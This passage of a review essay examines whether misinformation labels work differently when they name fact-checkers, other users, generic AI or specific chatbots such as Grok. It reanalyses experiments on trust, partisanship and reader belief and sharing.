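Explanations can also describe how a labeller works. Epstein, Foppiani and colleagues (2021), in *Do explanations increase the effectiveness of AI-crowd generated fake news warnings?*, tested such explanations with 1,473 American social media users. Each saw 20 headlines, half of them false, and rated from 1 to 6 how likely they would be to share each one. One group saw no labels. The rest saw a label on each false headline, attributed to an imaginary system that combined ordinary people's ratings with AI. Some of them also saw an explanation of how the system had produced the label.

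Without labels, people rated themselves 0.27 points more likely to share true headlines than false ones. The plain label widened this gap by 0.135 points, and the label with an explanation widened it by 0.217. Epstein and colleagues say the explanation roughly doubled the effect, though the figures give a factor of 1.6. Both labels' effects were significant, but the difference between them was not (p = 0.110).

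That p-value has an unusual meaning. Epstein and colleagues used a Bayesian model, which produces a large set of plausible values for an effect, and their p-value is the proportion of those values on the wrong side of zero. A value of 0.110 therefore means that, given the model, there was about an 89% chance that the explanation helped. The researchers reasonably ask for a larger study, but their result is not evidence that explanations add nothing.

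If the model coded false headlines as zero, as such models usually do, the plain label reduced intended sharing of false headlines by 0.155 points and the explained label by 0.161, almost the same amount. The explained label's extra gain in discernment would then come from true headlines, which carried no label. Knowing how the system worked may have given people more confidence in the headlines it did not flag.

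The experiment's design also made any effect of the explanation hard to detect. Everyone who saw labels had first read a description of the system, so even the plain-label group had effectively received an explanation. The comparison was closer to one between reading a description once and being reminded of it repeatedly. When the researchers later asked people in the plain-label group which labels they had seen, they were more likely to remember a label with an explanation than one without.

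More importantly, the explanation was the same on every post and gave no reason why a particular headline was false. A reader would have learned how the system assessed the airport photograph but not that the photograph came from another airport. Seo and colleagues' bar chart was only a little more specific. A general explanation takes little work because a platform writes it once. These results provide little evidence about whether a specific correction, like those in Drolsbach's notes, would help an algorithm's label more.

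### Which reasons persuade people

Hartwig, Doell and Reuter (2024), in *The Landscape of User-Centered Misinformation Interventions*, reviewed 163 studies and favour helping readers understand why a post may be misleading over just giving them a verdict. They argue that explanations can build trust and make people less likely to react against a warning. However, they cite a few individual studies for this claim and use the 163 studies mainly to classify interventions.

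More detailed corrections are not always more effective. Epstein and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Chan and colleagues in which detailed corrections worked better than brief ones, but also an experiment by Martel, Mosleh and Rand in which the style and depth of a correction made little difference. Tang, Rohles and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Just Warnings*, cite another meta-analysis, which linked longer and more complex fact-checks to smaller effects. One possible explanation for these mixed findings is that readers need enough detail to replace the false account, such as "The photograph shows a different airport in 2017", but find anything more a burden.

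Tang and colleagues also tested different kinds of reason in an experiment with 537 people. An AI system based its assessment of a post either on its content, such as writing style and factual correctness, or on its context, such as the source's reputation and other users' reactions. The kind of reason made little difference to how people's opinions changed or how much they trusted the system. People formed more nuanced opinions when the system gave a probability that the post was true instead of a true-or-false verdict. A probability could be useful for claims with mixed evidence, but it gives less guidance on an outright hoax.

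Some explanations can make a label less useful, as Lim and Perrault found when their label cited a post's rapid spread. Readers can't tell from a post's popularity what is false in it.

For community notes, the clearest sign of a persuasive explanation is a link. Solovev and Pröllochs (2025), in *References to unbiased sources increase the helpfulness of community fact-checks*, analysed 41,128 notes and 2.8 million ratings from October 2022 to June 2023. Nearly 89% of the notes linked to an outside source. The odds that raters found a note helpful were 2.33 times as high if it had a link. For example, if raters found notes without a link helpful 30% of the time, they would find notes with one helpful 50% of the time.

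The analysis can't show that the links caused the whole difference, because people who add links may also write more carefully or choose claims that are easier to disprove. The ratings also come from people who signed up to judge notes and who may look for a source as part of the task. Ordinary readers might pay less attention to sources. In the experiment by Altay and colleagues, adding a fact-check link to a user's comment made little difference, though participants couldn't open the link.

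Raters also gave significantly lower helpfulness ratings to notes that cited strongly partisan sites, on the left or the right. Half of all links went to media outlets, 18% to public authorities and only 3% to fact-checking organisations. A note signed only by "readers" can therefore still depend on the reputation of a named source, such as a news agency or a government department. Drolsbach's participants may have trusted the notes partly for their reasoning and partly for their sources. An experiment would have to vary the two separately to tell how much each contributed.

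## Does trust in the labeller explain the differences?

The arguments for labels from fact-checkers, algorithms and other users all depend on the assumption that readers believe a label more when they trust its source. Suppose the label on the airport photograph credits independent fact-checkers. A reader judges whether fact-checkers are competent enough to trace a photograph, honest enough to report what they find and neutral enough to treat both political sides alike. That judgement determines how far the reader accepts the verdict. A reader who accepts it stops believing that the photograph shows today's flood, and is then less likely to share it.

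This chain can break at any point. Readers may not notice the name, as many of Weikmann's Dutch participants seem not to have. They may trust fact-checkers in general but disagree with them about this photograph. Or they may accept the verdict and spread the post anyway. Carson et al. (2023) gave 8,235 people a fact-check of disinformation about former Australian prime minister Scott Morrison's response to flood victims, and varied the fact-check's source. Trust was high, but a third of participants were likely to engage with the disinformation despite trusting a fact-check that explicitly called it false. People can also engage with a post to criticise it, so some of that third might not have helped the claim.

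### Two claims about trust

"Trust matters" can mean that labels work better on people who already trust the labeller (moderation). It can also mean that changing the name on a label changes how much people trust it, which in turn changes what they believe (mediation).

Moderation makes the label effect depend on the reader:

label effect = b + d × T

Here T is how far a person's trust in the labeller is above or below average, b is the label's effect on someone with average trust, and d is how much that effect changes with each extra point of trust. To test whether the effect varies with trust, researchers measure trust before showing any posts, assign labels at random and check whether d differs from zero. Horne did this in *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* and found that the fact-checker label had less effect on people who trusted the news less, but the AI label's effect did not weaken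 in this way. Even a clear result doesn't prove that trust causes the difference, because people who distrust the news also differ from others in age, politics and many other ways.

Mediation needs two equations. Let N be 1 if the label names fact-checkers and 0 if it names other users:

trust = a₀ + a × N

belief = b₀ + c × N + b × trust

If the labeller's name changes trust by a, and each point of trust changes belief by b, then the name's effect on belief through trust is a × b. The remaining effect, c, does not run through trust. Randomly assigning names gives a sound estimate of a but not of b, because participants' levels of trust were not randomly assigned.

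Trust in the labeller can affect how strongly people respond to a label (moderation) without explaining any difference between sources (mediation). For example, fact-checker labels might work best on people who trust fact-checkers, but those same people might trust other users just as much. Changing the named source from fact-checkers to other users would then make no difference.

### Why measured trust is not enough

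Chua and Han (2026), in *How do users respond to AI fact-checkers?*, tried to measure mediation with 139 people in Singapore. Participants rated the credibility of four health posts, then saw one of the false posts again with a notice that a "U.S.-based" or "China-based" AI model had marked it as fake. They rated that post again and then answered nine questions about the AI's credibility.

The two labels' effects on the post's credibility differed by 0.319 points. Chua and Han estimated that the AI's perceived credibility accounted for about half of this difference (0.163 points), leaving 0.156 points unexplained. They nevertheless conclude that credibility accounted for the whole difference, because the unexplained part was not statistically significant.

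Even half could be an overestimate, because participants judged the AI after judging the post. Someone who already knew that a scare about Bluetooth earbuds was false would disbelieve the post, then give the AI credit for spotting it. High trust and low belief would then occur together even if trust did not affect belief.

Suppose, for example, that naming fact-checkers instead of users raises trust by 0.3 points and also lowers belief by 0.3 points, but that belief falls only because the label is easier to notice. Suppose also that people differ in what they know about the topic, and that each point of knowledge raises trust in a correct label by one point and lowers belief in the post by one point. Among people who saw the same name, belief then falls by one point for every extra point of trust, so b is −1. The analysis would attribute 0.3 × −1 = −0.3 points to trust, which is the entire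 effect of the name, even though trust has no effect on belief in this example.

Asking participants how much they trust the labeller before they see any posts would stop the verdicts from influencing their answers, but those who trust it more might still differ in knowledge or politics from those who trust it less. A better design would vary trust at random while keeping the labeller's name and verdict the same. Researchers could tell half the participants that 95% of the labeller's past verdicts had proved correct, and tell the other half that 70% had. If the first group believed the labelled posts less, the labeller's reputation would be the likely reason.

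### Changing what people know about the labeller

Details about a labeller can change how much people trust it. *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* (Glauser, 2026) describes a study by Martel and colleagues in which both Democratic-leaning and Republican-leaning participants preferred expert fact-checkers to laypeople. But they could find a "jury" of laypeople at least as trustworthy as experts if it was large, its members had consulted one another and it represented political groups equally. The words "other users" leave out these details, so community labels may inspire less trust than they would if people knew the process behind them. However, the study examined trust in the labeller, not belief in labelled posts.

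Sian Lee and colleagues, in *Partisan Fact-Checkers’ Warnings Can Effectively Correct Individuals’ Misbeliefs About Political Misinformation*, varied a labeller's reputation and measured belief. In April 2024 they asked 216 Americans to rate the accuracy of 12 political headlines, half of them fake, from 1 to 7. One group saw no warnings. Another read that a "Blue Fact-Checker" leaned liberal and often labelled conservative politicians' statements as false, then saw its warnings. A third saw warnings from a "Red Fact-Checker" with the opposite reputation. Both fact-checkers attached the same warning and correction to each fake headline.

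The table gives the average perceived accuracy of the fake headlines.

| Fake headline | No fact-checker | Fact-checker on the reader's side | Fact-checker on the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favours the reader's side | 4.24 | 2.64 | 2.81 |
| Favours the other side | 2.38 | 2.05 | 1.81 |

Openly partisan fact-checkers from the opposing side reduced belief in fake headlines about as much as those from the reader's own side. Averaged over all the fake headlines, the ratings were 2.34 with a fact-checker from the reader's side (third column) and 2.31 with one from the opposing side (last column), compared with 3.31 without a fact-checker. If readers mainly accepted verdicts from their own side, the ratings in the third column should be much lower than those in the last.

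In both rows, the fact-checker was more effective when its verdict hurt the side it supposedly favoured. A liberal fact-checker who rejects a claim that helps liberals has no obvious political motive, so readers may find the verdict more convincing. The gaps of 0.17 and 0.24 were not significant, however. Lee and colleagues cite earlier work by Berinsky in which such unlikely sources were more persuasive, but also work by Swire and colleagues in which the source's politics had little effect. If the pattern is real, readers judge neutrality from the name and the verdict together, and a survey question about trust in "fact-checkers" can't measure that.

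The experiment was small for comparing fact-checkers. If people's average ratings had a standard deviation of 1, the 95% interval for the difference between the two fact-checkers would extend about 0.33 points each way, a third of the warnings' effect. The researchers checked that participants understood which party each fact-checker favoured, but understanding this doesn't mean they distrusted the one that favoured the opposing party. Each warning also came with a correction, so participants could consider the reasons it gave as well as the fact-checker's reputation.

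### What people assume about machines

Trust in an algorithm may depend less on its record than on what people assume about machines in general. The machine heuristic has a positive form, the assumption that machines are more objective and precise than people, and a negative form, the assumption that they lack human judgement. The same reader can hold both, and might consider an algorithm ideal for matching the airport photograph with an older copy but unfit to decide whether a politician's remark is misleading in context. The two assumptions could cancel out, so that people trust AI and human labels equally on average even though each assumption has a strong effect.

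In the experiment by Liao and colleagues, people's trust varied with how strongly the system brought each assumption about machines to mind. The negative assumption was more likely to come up when the fact-checker looked for corroborating evidence. Studies may therefore disagree about AI labels because some describe a task that suits a machine and others describe one that seems to need a person.

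But Liao and colleagues randomly assigned the type of fact-checker and its method, not participants' assumptions about them. Someone who trusts an AI system for another reason, such as having used one before, may also describe it as objective when asked. The link between the heuristic and trust may therefore not be causal, and the same is true of Chua and Han's link between trust and belief.

Wang and Ophir (2026), in *Can professional or AI fact-checking protect trust in journalism from political attacks?*, tested a prediction that follows from the positive form. If an AI's name works by suggesting objectivity, it should help most among people who most firmly believe that machines are objective. In their experiment, 526 people read a political influencer's attack on a news outlet, with fact-checks attributed to AI or to humans. The fact-checks attributed to AI were no more effective than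 those attributed to humans, even among strong believers in the machine heuristic.

This counts against the heuristic, though a sample of 526 can rule out only a large effect. The researchers might have compared the half of the sample more convinced of the heuristic with the half less convinced. If every participant saw a fact-check, half from each source, that comparison would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference in the AI's advantage only if the difference was about half a standard deviation or more. Whether participants had the same political identity as the influencer more clearly affected how accurate they found the post, how credible they found the fact-checker, how much they trusted the outlet and whether they would share the post. Explaining how the fact-checker worked narrowed the partisan gap in how credible participants found it.

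AI can seem more neutral without being more persuasive. In *Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking*, Chae and Tewksbury (2024) ran three experiments with 3,978 people, who read fact-checks identified as human-written or AI-assisted. Learning that a fact-check was AI-assisted sometimes made Republicans see less political bias in it. But fact-checks also helped people without a prior positive attitude to AI tell true claims from false ones. Conservatives in Jia's study also rated the algorithmic label as less biased than the fact-checker label, but the two labels' effects on their beliefs did not differ significantly.

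Trust also varies too little between some named sources to explain much difference in their labels' effects. When Drolsbach and colleagues attributed a bare label to other users instead of experts, average trust fell by only about two points out of 100. Even if each point of lost trust made the label a full point less persuasive, the two labels' effects would hardly differ. Liu and colleagues likewise found similar credibility ratings for AI, professionals and community notes. If trust explains the effects of labels, sources that people trust about equally should have similar effects, but the effects would also be similar if the named source had no influence at all.

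### Labels on people who distrust fact-checkers

The biggest challenge to the trust account comes from Cameron Martel and David Rand, who asked whether fact-checker labels work on people who say they distrust fact-checkers. MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Online Fact-Checker Labels Work* (2024) summarises their research. They first surveyed 1,000 social media users to validate a measure made up of eight questions about trust in fact-checkers, such as how often fact-checkers could be trusted to check the news fairly. Republicans trusted fact-checkers less than Democrats did. Trust was lower still among Republicans who knew more about news, reasoned more analytically and had better web skills, so ignorance of how fact-checkers work doesn't explain the distrust.

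Martel and Rand then ran 21 experiments in 2021 and 2022 with 14,133 Americans recruited through several online services. Each participant saw 12 to 36 headlines, some true and some false. In ten experiments they rated how accurate each headline was, and in the other eleven how likely they were to share it. A control group saw no labels, while the rest saw warnings like Facebook's on most of the false headlines.

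The table shows how much lower the ratings of labelled false headlines were than in the control group.

| Outcome | All participants | People with low trust in fact-checkers |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | −27.6% | −12.9% |
| Sharing intention | −24.6% | −16.7% |

Both reductions among distrustful people were significant. MIT Sloan's *Warning labels from fact checkers work* (2024) reports that the labels worked even in the least trusting quarter of participants, and that Martel and Rand saw no evidence of a backfire effect, in which a warning makes people believe or share a post more.

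In these results, labels worked even on people who distrusted the labeller, but less well than on average. Distrustful people's relative reduction in belief was slightly less than half the average, and their relative reduction in sharing was about two-thirds of the average. The averages include distrustful people, so the gap between them and trusting people must be wider than the gap between them and the average. In an earlier analysis of 21 experiments with 15,983 people, Martel (2023) found that trust changed the labels' effect on perceived accuracy, but found no evidence that it changed their effect on sharing.

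The percentages are also relative to each group's starting point. If distrustful people believed false headlines more to begin with, a 12.9% cut would be a larger absolute drop than it seems. People who score low on a trust scale may also still have some trust in fact-checkers, since someone can think they are often unfair but right more often than not.

Martel and Rand offer five possible explanations, and in two of them trust still affects how people respond to labels. Some Republicans may express more distrust than they feel, because party leaders have taught them to see fact-checkers as opponents. This can't fully explain the results, because people's trust scores also predicted whether they would choose to see warning labels in a later task. The other possibility is that people trust fact-checkers' skill but distrust how they choose what to check. A conservative could accept that the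 airport photograph dates from 2017 and still complain that nobody checks photographs posted by liberals. That reader would believe the label despite scoring low on a general measure of trust.

The remaining explanations are that people can recognise a particular headline as false while still being sceptical of fact-checkers, that they worry about their reputation, and that a warning prompts them to look for other signs of falsehood. None of these requires much trust in the labeller.

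The labels in these experiments reduced belief even among distrustful people, but they all credited fact-checkers, so the results can't show whether another name would have reduced it further. Horne's AI label had a significantly larger effect than the fact-checker label among people who distrusted the news.

### When a name helps some readers and hurts others

A European experiment suggests that people can respond in opposite ways to a named source even when the average effect is near zero. In October 2022, researchers showed 5,228 people in Germany, Greece, Ireland and Poland a misleading article about climate change or COVID-19. Some participants read a correction after the article, and others read a warning about common misleading tactics before it. Half of each group saw a message that named the European Commission as its source, and the other half saw the same message without a source.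 Later, everyone rated how much they trusted the European Union.

Participants found the corrections and warnings slightly more relevant and authentic when they carried the Commission's name. But naming the Commission made no significant difference, on average, to how much participants agreed with the false claim, how credible they found the article or how willing they were to share it.

The corrections' effect on credibility did depend on trust. A correction from the Commission lowered the article's credibility more than an anonymous one among people who trusted the EU, and less among people who distrusted it. For each additional standard deviation of trust, naming the Commission lowered credibility by about another half a point on a scale from 0 to 16 (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.94). The effect of naming it therefore differed by about a point between people one standard deviation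 below average trust and people one above, which is nearly as much as the correction's whole effect.

This design is more informative than most because it compares a named source with an unnamed one and measures trust in the named institution. But the pattern did not appear for sharing or for the advance warnings. For agreement with the claim, it disappeared once the researchers controlled for participants' other characteristics. When they analysed the countries separately, the credibility result was significant only in Greece.

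Another problem is that the experiment measured trust after people had read the corrections. People who had read a correction reported significantly more trust in the EU than people who had read nothing, so the experiment may have changed the trust that was supposed to explain its results. The researchers urge great caution and call for experiments that measure trust first or change it directly.

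### How distrust can weaken a label without cancelling it

A reader doesn't need to think a labeller is fair to learn something from its verdict. The label is informative as long as the reader thinks the labeller marks false posts more often than true ones. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

odds that the post is false after the label = odds before × (share of false posts labelled ÷ share of true posts labelled)

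Suppose a reader thinks the airport photograph is equally likely to be genuine or misleading. If this reader expects fact-checkers to label 80% of false posts and 10% of true ones, a labelled post should seem eight times as likely to be false as true, which is an 89% chance of being false. A distrustful reader might expect them to label 60% of false posts and 40% of true ones. The post should then seem only 1.5 times as likely to be false as true, which is a 60% chance. The label should have no effect on belief only if the reader thinks true and false posts are equally likely to be labelled, and it should make the post more believable only if the reader thinks true posts are more likely to be labelled.

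Few readers make such calculations, but the rule shows why Martel and Rand's results are compatible with a role for trust. It also fits the hint in Lee's experiment that a verdict against the labeller's own side persuades more. Readers who think a liberal fact-checker protects liberals will expect it to put warnings on very few true liberal posts, so a warning on a liberal post is strong evidence that the post is false.

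A label's effect also depends on what the reader believed before seeing it. If the photograph came from a news outlet that the reader trusted, the reader might start out 90% sure that it was genuine. The trusted fact-checker's label would then raise the chance that it was misleading only to 47%, and the distrusted one's to 14%. Experiments described by the University of Colorado Boulder found a similar complication when false claims came from well-known or trusted sources, particularly with human fact-checkers. A survey that measured only trust in labellers would miss this, because readers also weigh the labeller against whoever posted the claim.

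### Effects that need no trust

A warning may simply remind people to think about whether a post is true. Such reminders can work without a labeller or a verdict. Glauser reports that Hause Lin and colleagues tested advertisements on Facebook and Twitter that asked people to consider accuracy before sharing. In a study of 33 million Facebook users, the advertisements reduced misinformation sharing by 2.6% among people who had shared it before. On Twitter, the reduction in a similar group was up to 6.3%.

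These effects are much smaller than the 16.7% drop in sharing intentions among Martel and Rand's distrustful participants, but aren't directly comparable. The advertisements appeared separately from the false posts, and the researchers tracked real sharing. Martel and Rand's participants saw labels on the posts themselves and were asked whether they would share them. A reminder on the post itself could have a larger effect.

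The idea that labels remind people to think about accuracy explains their effect on sharing better than their effect on belief. In experiments on perceived accuracy, researchers ask every participant, including those in the control group, how accurate each post is, so a label can hardly be what makes them think about accuracy. A label can still draw attention to a particular post, but that alone probably doesn't explain the 12.9% drop in belief among distrustful participants. They may also have partly accepted the verdict, for example, or wanted to give the answer the researchers seemed to expect.

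Concern for reputation, by contrast, should affect sharing more than belief. Someone who thinks fact-checkers are biased may still avoid posting something marked "False" where friends can see it. This would help explain why, in Martel's earlier analysis, trust made less difference to sharing than to belief.

Reminders and reputation can explain why a label works, but they give little reason to expect one name to work better than another, since a label from an algorithm can also serve as a reminder. If these effects account for much of what labels do, the differences between names will be small even when people have strong opinions about the labellers. Reputation could be a partial exception, since people may care more about a public rebuke from journalists than one from a machine, especially if their friends respect journalists. Testing that would require participants to answer in front of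 others, but in most of these experiments they answered in private.

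## Do the reader's politics and the particular AI decide the result?

In the 2020 experiment by Yaqub and colleagues, naming AI as the labeller raised Republicans' intended sharing of false and satirical headlines by 8.1%. In a September 2025 experiment, an AI label reduced Republicans' engagement with false posts more than a fact-checker label did. Republicans may have come to view AI more favourably as chatbots became part of daily life, or the two experiments may have measured different things. People also now know AI systems by name, and some of those systems have political reputations.

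### Republicans and Trump's false statements

The 2025 result comes from Hegemann's *The effects of different fact-checking interventions on engagement with political misinformation*. Hegemann recruited 1,450 Republicans through Prolific, an online survey platform, and showed each of them 17 posts in a simulated Facebook feed. In the posts, invented users endorsed real statements by Donald Trump, of which five were true and twelve were false or misleading. Each false or misleading post had an equal chance of carrying no label or a label that named fact-checkers, other users or AI.

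In *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement*, Hegemann (2025) let participants use the feed as they would at home and counted any reaction, repost or comment as engagement. The main analysis leaves out 241 people who never engaged with anything. The table shows engagement with unlabelled false posts, then the change under each label in percentage points. An asterisk marks a significant change.

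| Label on false posts | Main analysis | Non-engagers included | Weighted to match US Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 53.3% | 57.6% |
| Fact-checkers | −1.0 | −1.5* | −0.9 |
| Other users | −2.1* | −2.7* | −1.8* |
| AI | −2.3* | −2.8* | −2.5* |

Hegemann had predicted, partly from the 2020 result, that AI would do worse than both other users and fact-checkers. Instead, AI did significantly better than fact-checkers in the main analysis, by 1.3 points. The difference remained significant when she included the non-engagers, weighted the sample or controlled for age, gender, ethnicity and education. Other users also did significantly better than fact-checkers, but only in the main analysis. The difference between AI and other users was not significant in any analysis.

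AI and other users seem to have done about equally well, and both were probably a little ahead of fact-checkers. Other users' lead over fact-checkers stayed at about one point in every version, but it was close to the cut-off for significance, so it was significant in some versions and not in others. AI's lead was only slightly larger, so these checks don't show that AI is more reliable than other users.

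Hegemann also concludes that fact-checkers did not influence engagement, which is too strong. In the main analysis, the 95% interval for their effect runs from about −2 points to zero, and the effect became significant once she included participants who never engaged. That second result is hard to interpret, however, because the two analyses seem to differ in some other way too. These participants have an engagement rate of zero under every label, so including them should lower the baseline to about 48% and shrink the labels' effects by about a sixth. In the published figures, the baseline falls only to 53.3% and the effects grow.

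The table of contrasts between labellers also contains errors. It gives AI's lead over fact-checkers in the main analysis as 2.3 points, but that is AI's effect compared with no label. The coefficients and Hegemann's text both give 1.3. For the weighted sample, the table gives AI's lead as 1.3 points over fact-checkers and 0.1 over other users, but the coefficients imply 1.6 and 0.7. None of the corrections would reverse the order of the labels.

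All these effects are small. Each label appeared on roughly 3,600 false posts in the main analysis, and participants engaged with about 2,050 of those labelled by fact-checkers and 2,000 of those labelled by AI. Some of that engagement may have been hostile, since an angry comment counted the same as a repost.

The posts were a hard test for any label because Republicans were reading claims by their own party's leader, many of which they had probably heard before, and a label was unlikely to change their minds about him. The experiment is therefore useful to a platform that wants to know how labels perform on its most politically loaded posts. Its results are less relevant to the flooded airport photograph, which few people have a political reason to defend.

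Labels helped participants distinguish true statements from false ones. Participants engaged with true posts 1.5 points more often than with false ones when neither had labels, and 4.4 points more often when both did. A drop in engagement with false posts accounts for 1.8 points of that improvement, and a non-significant rise in engagement with true posts accounts for the rest.

### Why the change since 2020 is hard to explain

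The two experiments differed in almost every way, so the five years of experience with AI that people gained between them may not explain the different results.

| | 2020 experiment | 2025 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | Perhaps 100 per label, in a sample of all parties | 1,450, each of whom could see every label |
| Posts | News headlines, including satire | Users' posts endorsing Trump's statements |
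| Outcome | Stated willingness to share with friends | Reactions, reposts and comments in a simulated feed |
| AI label | Named "computer algorithms using AI" | Named AI |
| Comparison | A separate group that saw no labels | Unlabelled posts in the same feed |

Some of these differences could affect how the labels rank. "Computer algorithms" may remind readers of the hidden systems that choose what people see on social media, which many conservatives accuse of bias, while "AI" in 2025 may remind them of a chatbot they use at work. People who saw several names in one feed could also compare them, which participants in the 2020 experiment could not do.

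The fact-checkers' results also count against the idea that only attitudes to AI changed. In 2020, the fact-checker label reduced Republicans' intended sharing by 19%. In 2025, it reduced engagement by 1.7% in relative terms, and the AI label reduced it by 4.0%. The fact-checker label's effect therefore shrank by about 17 percentage points, while the AI label's improved by about 12. If Republicans had only become more comfortable with AI, the fact-checker label should have worked about as well as before. Either they also turned against fact-checkers, or the new posts and the new way of measuring engagement made every label look weaker.

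Republicans may never have had the strong aversion to AI labels that the 2020 figure suggests, because the 8.1% rise could easily have been chance. Jia and colleagues found that an algorithmic label lowered conservatives' belief in false posts in 2021, well before ChatGPT's release, although it did not significantly reduce their willingness to share posts by conservative candidates.

Hegemann suggests that Republicans may see AI as less biased than fact-checkers or other users, but the experiment did not measure this. It also included no Democrats, who might have responded to the three names in the same order, so it can't show whether the readers' politics decided the result. To find out whether attitudes have changed, researchers could repeat the 2020 experiment with its original headlines and labels and add a label that names AI in the newer wording.

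The sample was also younger and more educated than US Republicans in general. About a third of participants were 50 or older, compared with 65% of Republicans, and more than half had a university degree, compared with 36%. Younger graduates on an online survey platform probably use AI more than most people. Weighting the results corrects for age and education, but it can't correct for survey workers being more familiar with technology than other people their age.

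### The idea of AI as a neutral referee

Hegemann's explanation is a version of the machine heuristic. If partisans see AI as neutral, they should accept its verdict more readily when it goes against them.

The main support comes from the two experiments by Moon and colleagues, in which people judged a fact-check's credibility with less partisan bias when it was attributed to AI or a crowd instead of human experts. In the experiment with 645 people, described by the Institute for Public Relations, participants showed this bias by finding corrections less credible if they cleared the opposing party.

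The crowd may have looked less partisan partly because participants found its correction less credible, rating it 3.66 on average, significantly below AI's 3.89. AI reduced the bias without losing credibility overall.

*Fact-checking in the age of AI* (Moon and Kahlor, 2025) extended the work to climate change and nuclear energy as well as COVID-19. Participants read a false tweet in which a politician accused the other party of something disgraceful, such as hiding the dangers of nuclear waste or sending COVID-19 money to its own supporters. They then read a correction, with evidence, from either scientists or AI. Party loyalty had less influence on how credible and acceptable people found the correction when it came from AI. According to the University of Florida's *Don't Believe Everything You Read Online*, people also had less trust in stories that benefited their party once an AI had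 refuted them. This finding comes closer than the earlier experiments to showing whether people believe the false post itself.

The university's explanation is that readers see AI as objective but flawed, so its verdict interrupts their habit of judging a claim by whether it feels true to someone on their political side. That is different from simply trusting a machine. If the explanation is right, AI labels might lose some of their effect as AI verdicts become routine.

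People can believe a correction without changing their political loyalties. Chae and Tewksbury found that neither human nor AI fact-checks significantly changed how participants felt about the politicians concerned or how competent they thought them. People may accept a correction about a politician partly because they can stop believing the claim and still support the politician.

In all these experiments the labeller was simply "AI", with no brand, owner or history, so readers could not judge it by its reputation. On a real platform the AI is usually a product, and readers may know who owns it.

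### When the AI is Grok

Elon Musk owns X and has presented its chatbot, Grok, as an alternative to "woke" AI. Perplexity has no comparable political reputation. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand also compared responses to the two names in a preregistered experiment with 1,592 Americans (they recorded their plan in advance). Responses split by party when participants knew that a fact-check came from Grok, but not when they knew that it came from Perplexity.

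The split is the clearest evidence that the particular AI matters. Participants in both cases knew that an AI had done the checking, so a general belief that machines are objective can't explain the split. Republicans presumably trusted Grok more than Democrats did because they associated it with Musk. But confirming that the two AIs differ in this way would require a direct comparison.

The usage data also show a partisan split, with Republicans preferring Grok and Democrats preferring Perplexity. Renault and colleagues see this as a sign that attitudes to specific AI models are becoming polarised. Yet Perplexity's fact-checks did not divide participants in the experiment along party lines. Some Democrats may choose Perplexity to avoid Grok, without thinking especially highly of it. People's choice of an AI therefore does not reliably predict how they would respond to its name on a label.

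Republicans who expect Grok to rate posts in their favour will often be disappointed. Supporters of both parties are more likely to ask for checks on Republicans' posts, and both chatbots are more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate. This doesn't necessarily mean the chatbots are biased against Republicans. Renault and colleagues note that professional fact-checkers and crowds show the same pattern, and the posts people choose to query are not a random sample of either party's posts.

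If readers pay attention to a source's interests, a Grok verdict against a Republican claim could be especially convincing to Republicans, who can't easily blame it on liberal bias. Democrats would have more reason to doubt Grok when it defended a Republican. So a label with Grok's name might work well on false Republican posts and poorly on false Democratic ones, even if Grok judged both correctly.

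The choice of AI can also change the verdict. Grok and Perplexity agreed on 52.6% of the posts that both rated. On 13.6% of them, one chatbot rated the claim true and the other rated it false. If Republicans mostly ask one and Democrats mostly ask the other, some of them will get opposite answers about the same post from chatbots they trust. A single label under the post would at least show everyone the same verdict.

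### Reputation and behaviour

An AI's political reputation may not match its answers. *AI's Political Architecture* describes research in which Americans rated major AI models' answers to contentious political questions. Among models released by late summer 2025, they judged Grok's answers the most left-wing. Even Democrats thought almost all the models leaned left on these questions. Republicans who preferred Grok in 2025 may therefore have been responding to Musk's name more than to the chatbot's answers.

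Newer versions can behave differently. *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* ("Grok chooses Republicans and OpenAI chooses Democrats"; Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report from October, described a test by Convovo, a research and design studio. Researchers told two models to name one candidate in each of almost 500 races in the US midterm elections. Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92% of its answers, while OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97%. The researchers used the versions that developers build into their own products; the consumer apps refused to choose. A model that strongly favors one party when choosing candidates could still check facts accurately, but publicity about such results could change how readers see a label from either company.

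The AI's stated nationality can have a similar effect. In Singapore, Chua and Han tested "U.S.-based" and "China-based" AI labels, which lowered a false health post's credibility from 4.32 to 1.54 out of 5 on average. The two labels' effects differed by about a ninth of that drop. Chua and Han had argued that people associate American AI with openness and Chinese AI with censorship, but they don't state plainly which label worked better. The experiment also had no group that rated the post twice without a label, so some of the drop may reflect what participants thought the researchers wanted. This problem affects the difference between the two labels less, because both groups saw the word "fake".

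### Chatbots with visible politics

The strongest evidence against a large role for politics comes from He and colleagues. Their 705 participants checked headlines with left-leaning and right-leaning chatbots, both built on GPT 5.1. The researchers told one chatbot to reflect left-leaning principles and limited its searches to left-leaning outlets. They gave the other right-leaning principles and outlets.

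An introduction listed outlets that each chatbot would use, such as MSNBC and *The Guardian* for one and Fox News and Breitbart for the other, and coloured badges marked each source's leaning. Nobody told participants that the chatbots were liberal or conservative, but most participants recognised the chatbots' politics.

In the first experiment, 412 people used both chatbots, in random order. The distance between a participant's politics and the chatbot's did not significantly affect how much their trust in false headlines fell. Conservatives generally responded much the same way when the left-leaning chatbot told them a headline was false as when the right-leaning one did.

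Politics did affect true headlines that clashed with the reader's own views. The published coefficients allow an estimate of how much. The chatbot's effect on trust in a true headline changes by

0.099 − 0.051 × D

for each extra point of political distance between the reader and the chatbot, where D is the distance between the reader and the headline on a seven-point scale. On a headline four points away, the result is about −0.1. A chatbot three points further from the reader would then raise trust by about 0.3 less, compared with an average gain of 0.93 when the chatbot correctly confirmed a true headline. For headlines close to the reader's politics, the chatbot's leaning made no clear difference.

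So readers seemed to resist mainly when a chatbot from the other political side told them to believe that side's news. But a misinformation label is advice to disbelieve a post, and a chatbot's visible politics did little harm when it gave that kind of advice.

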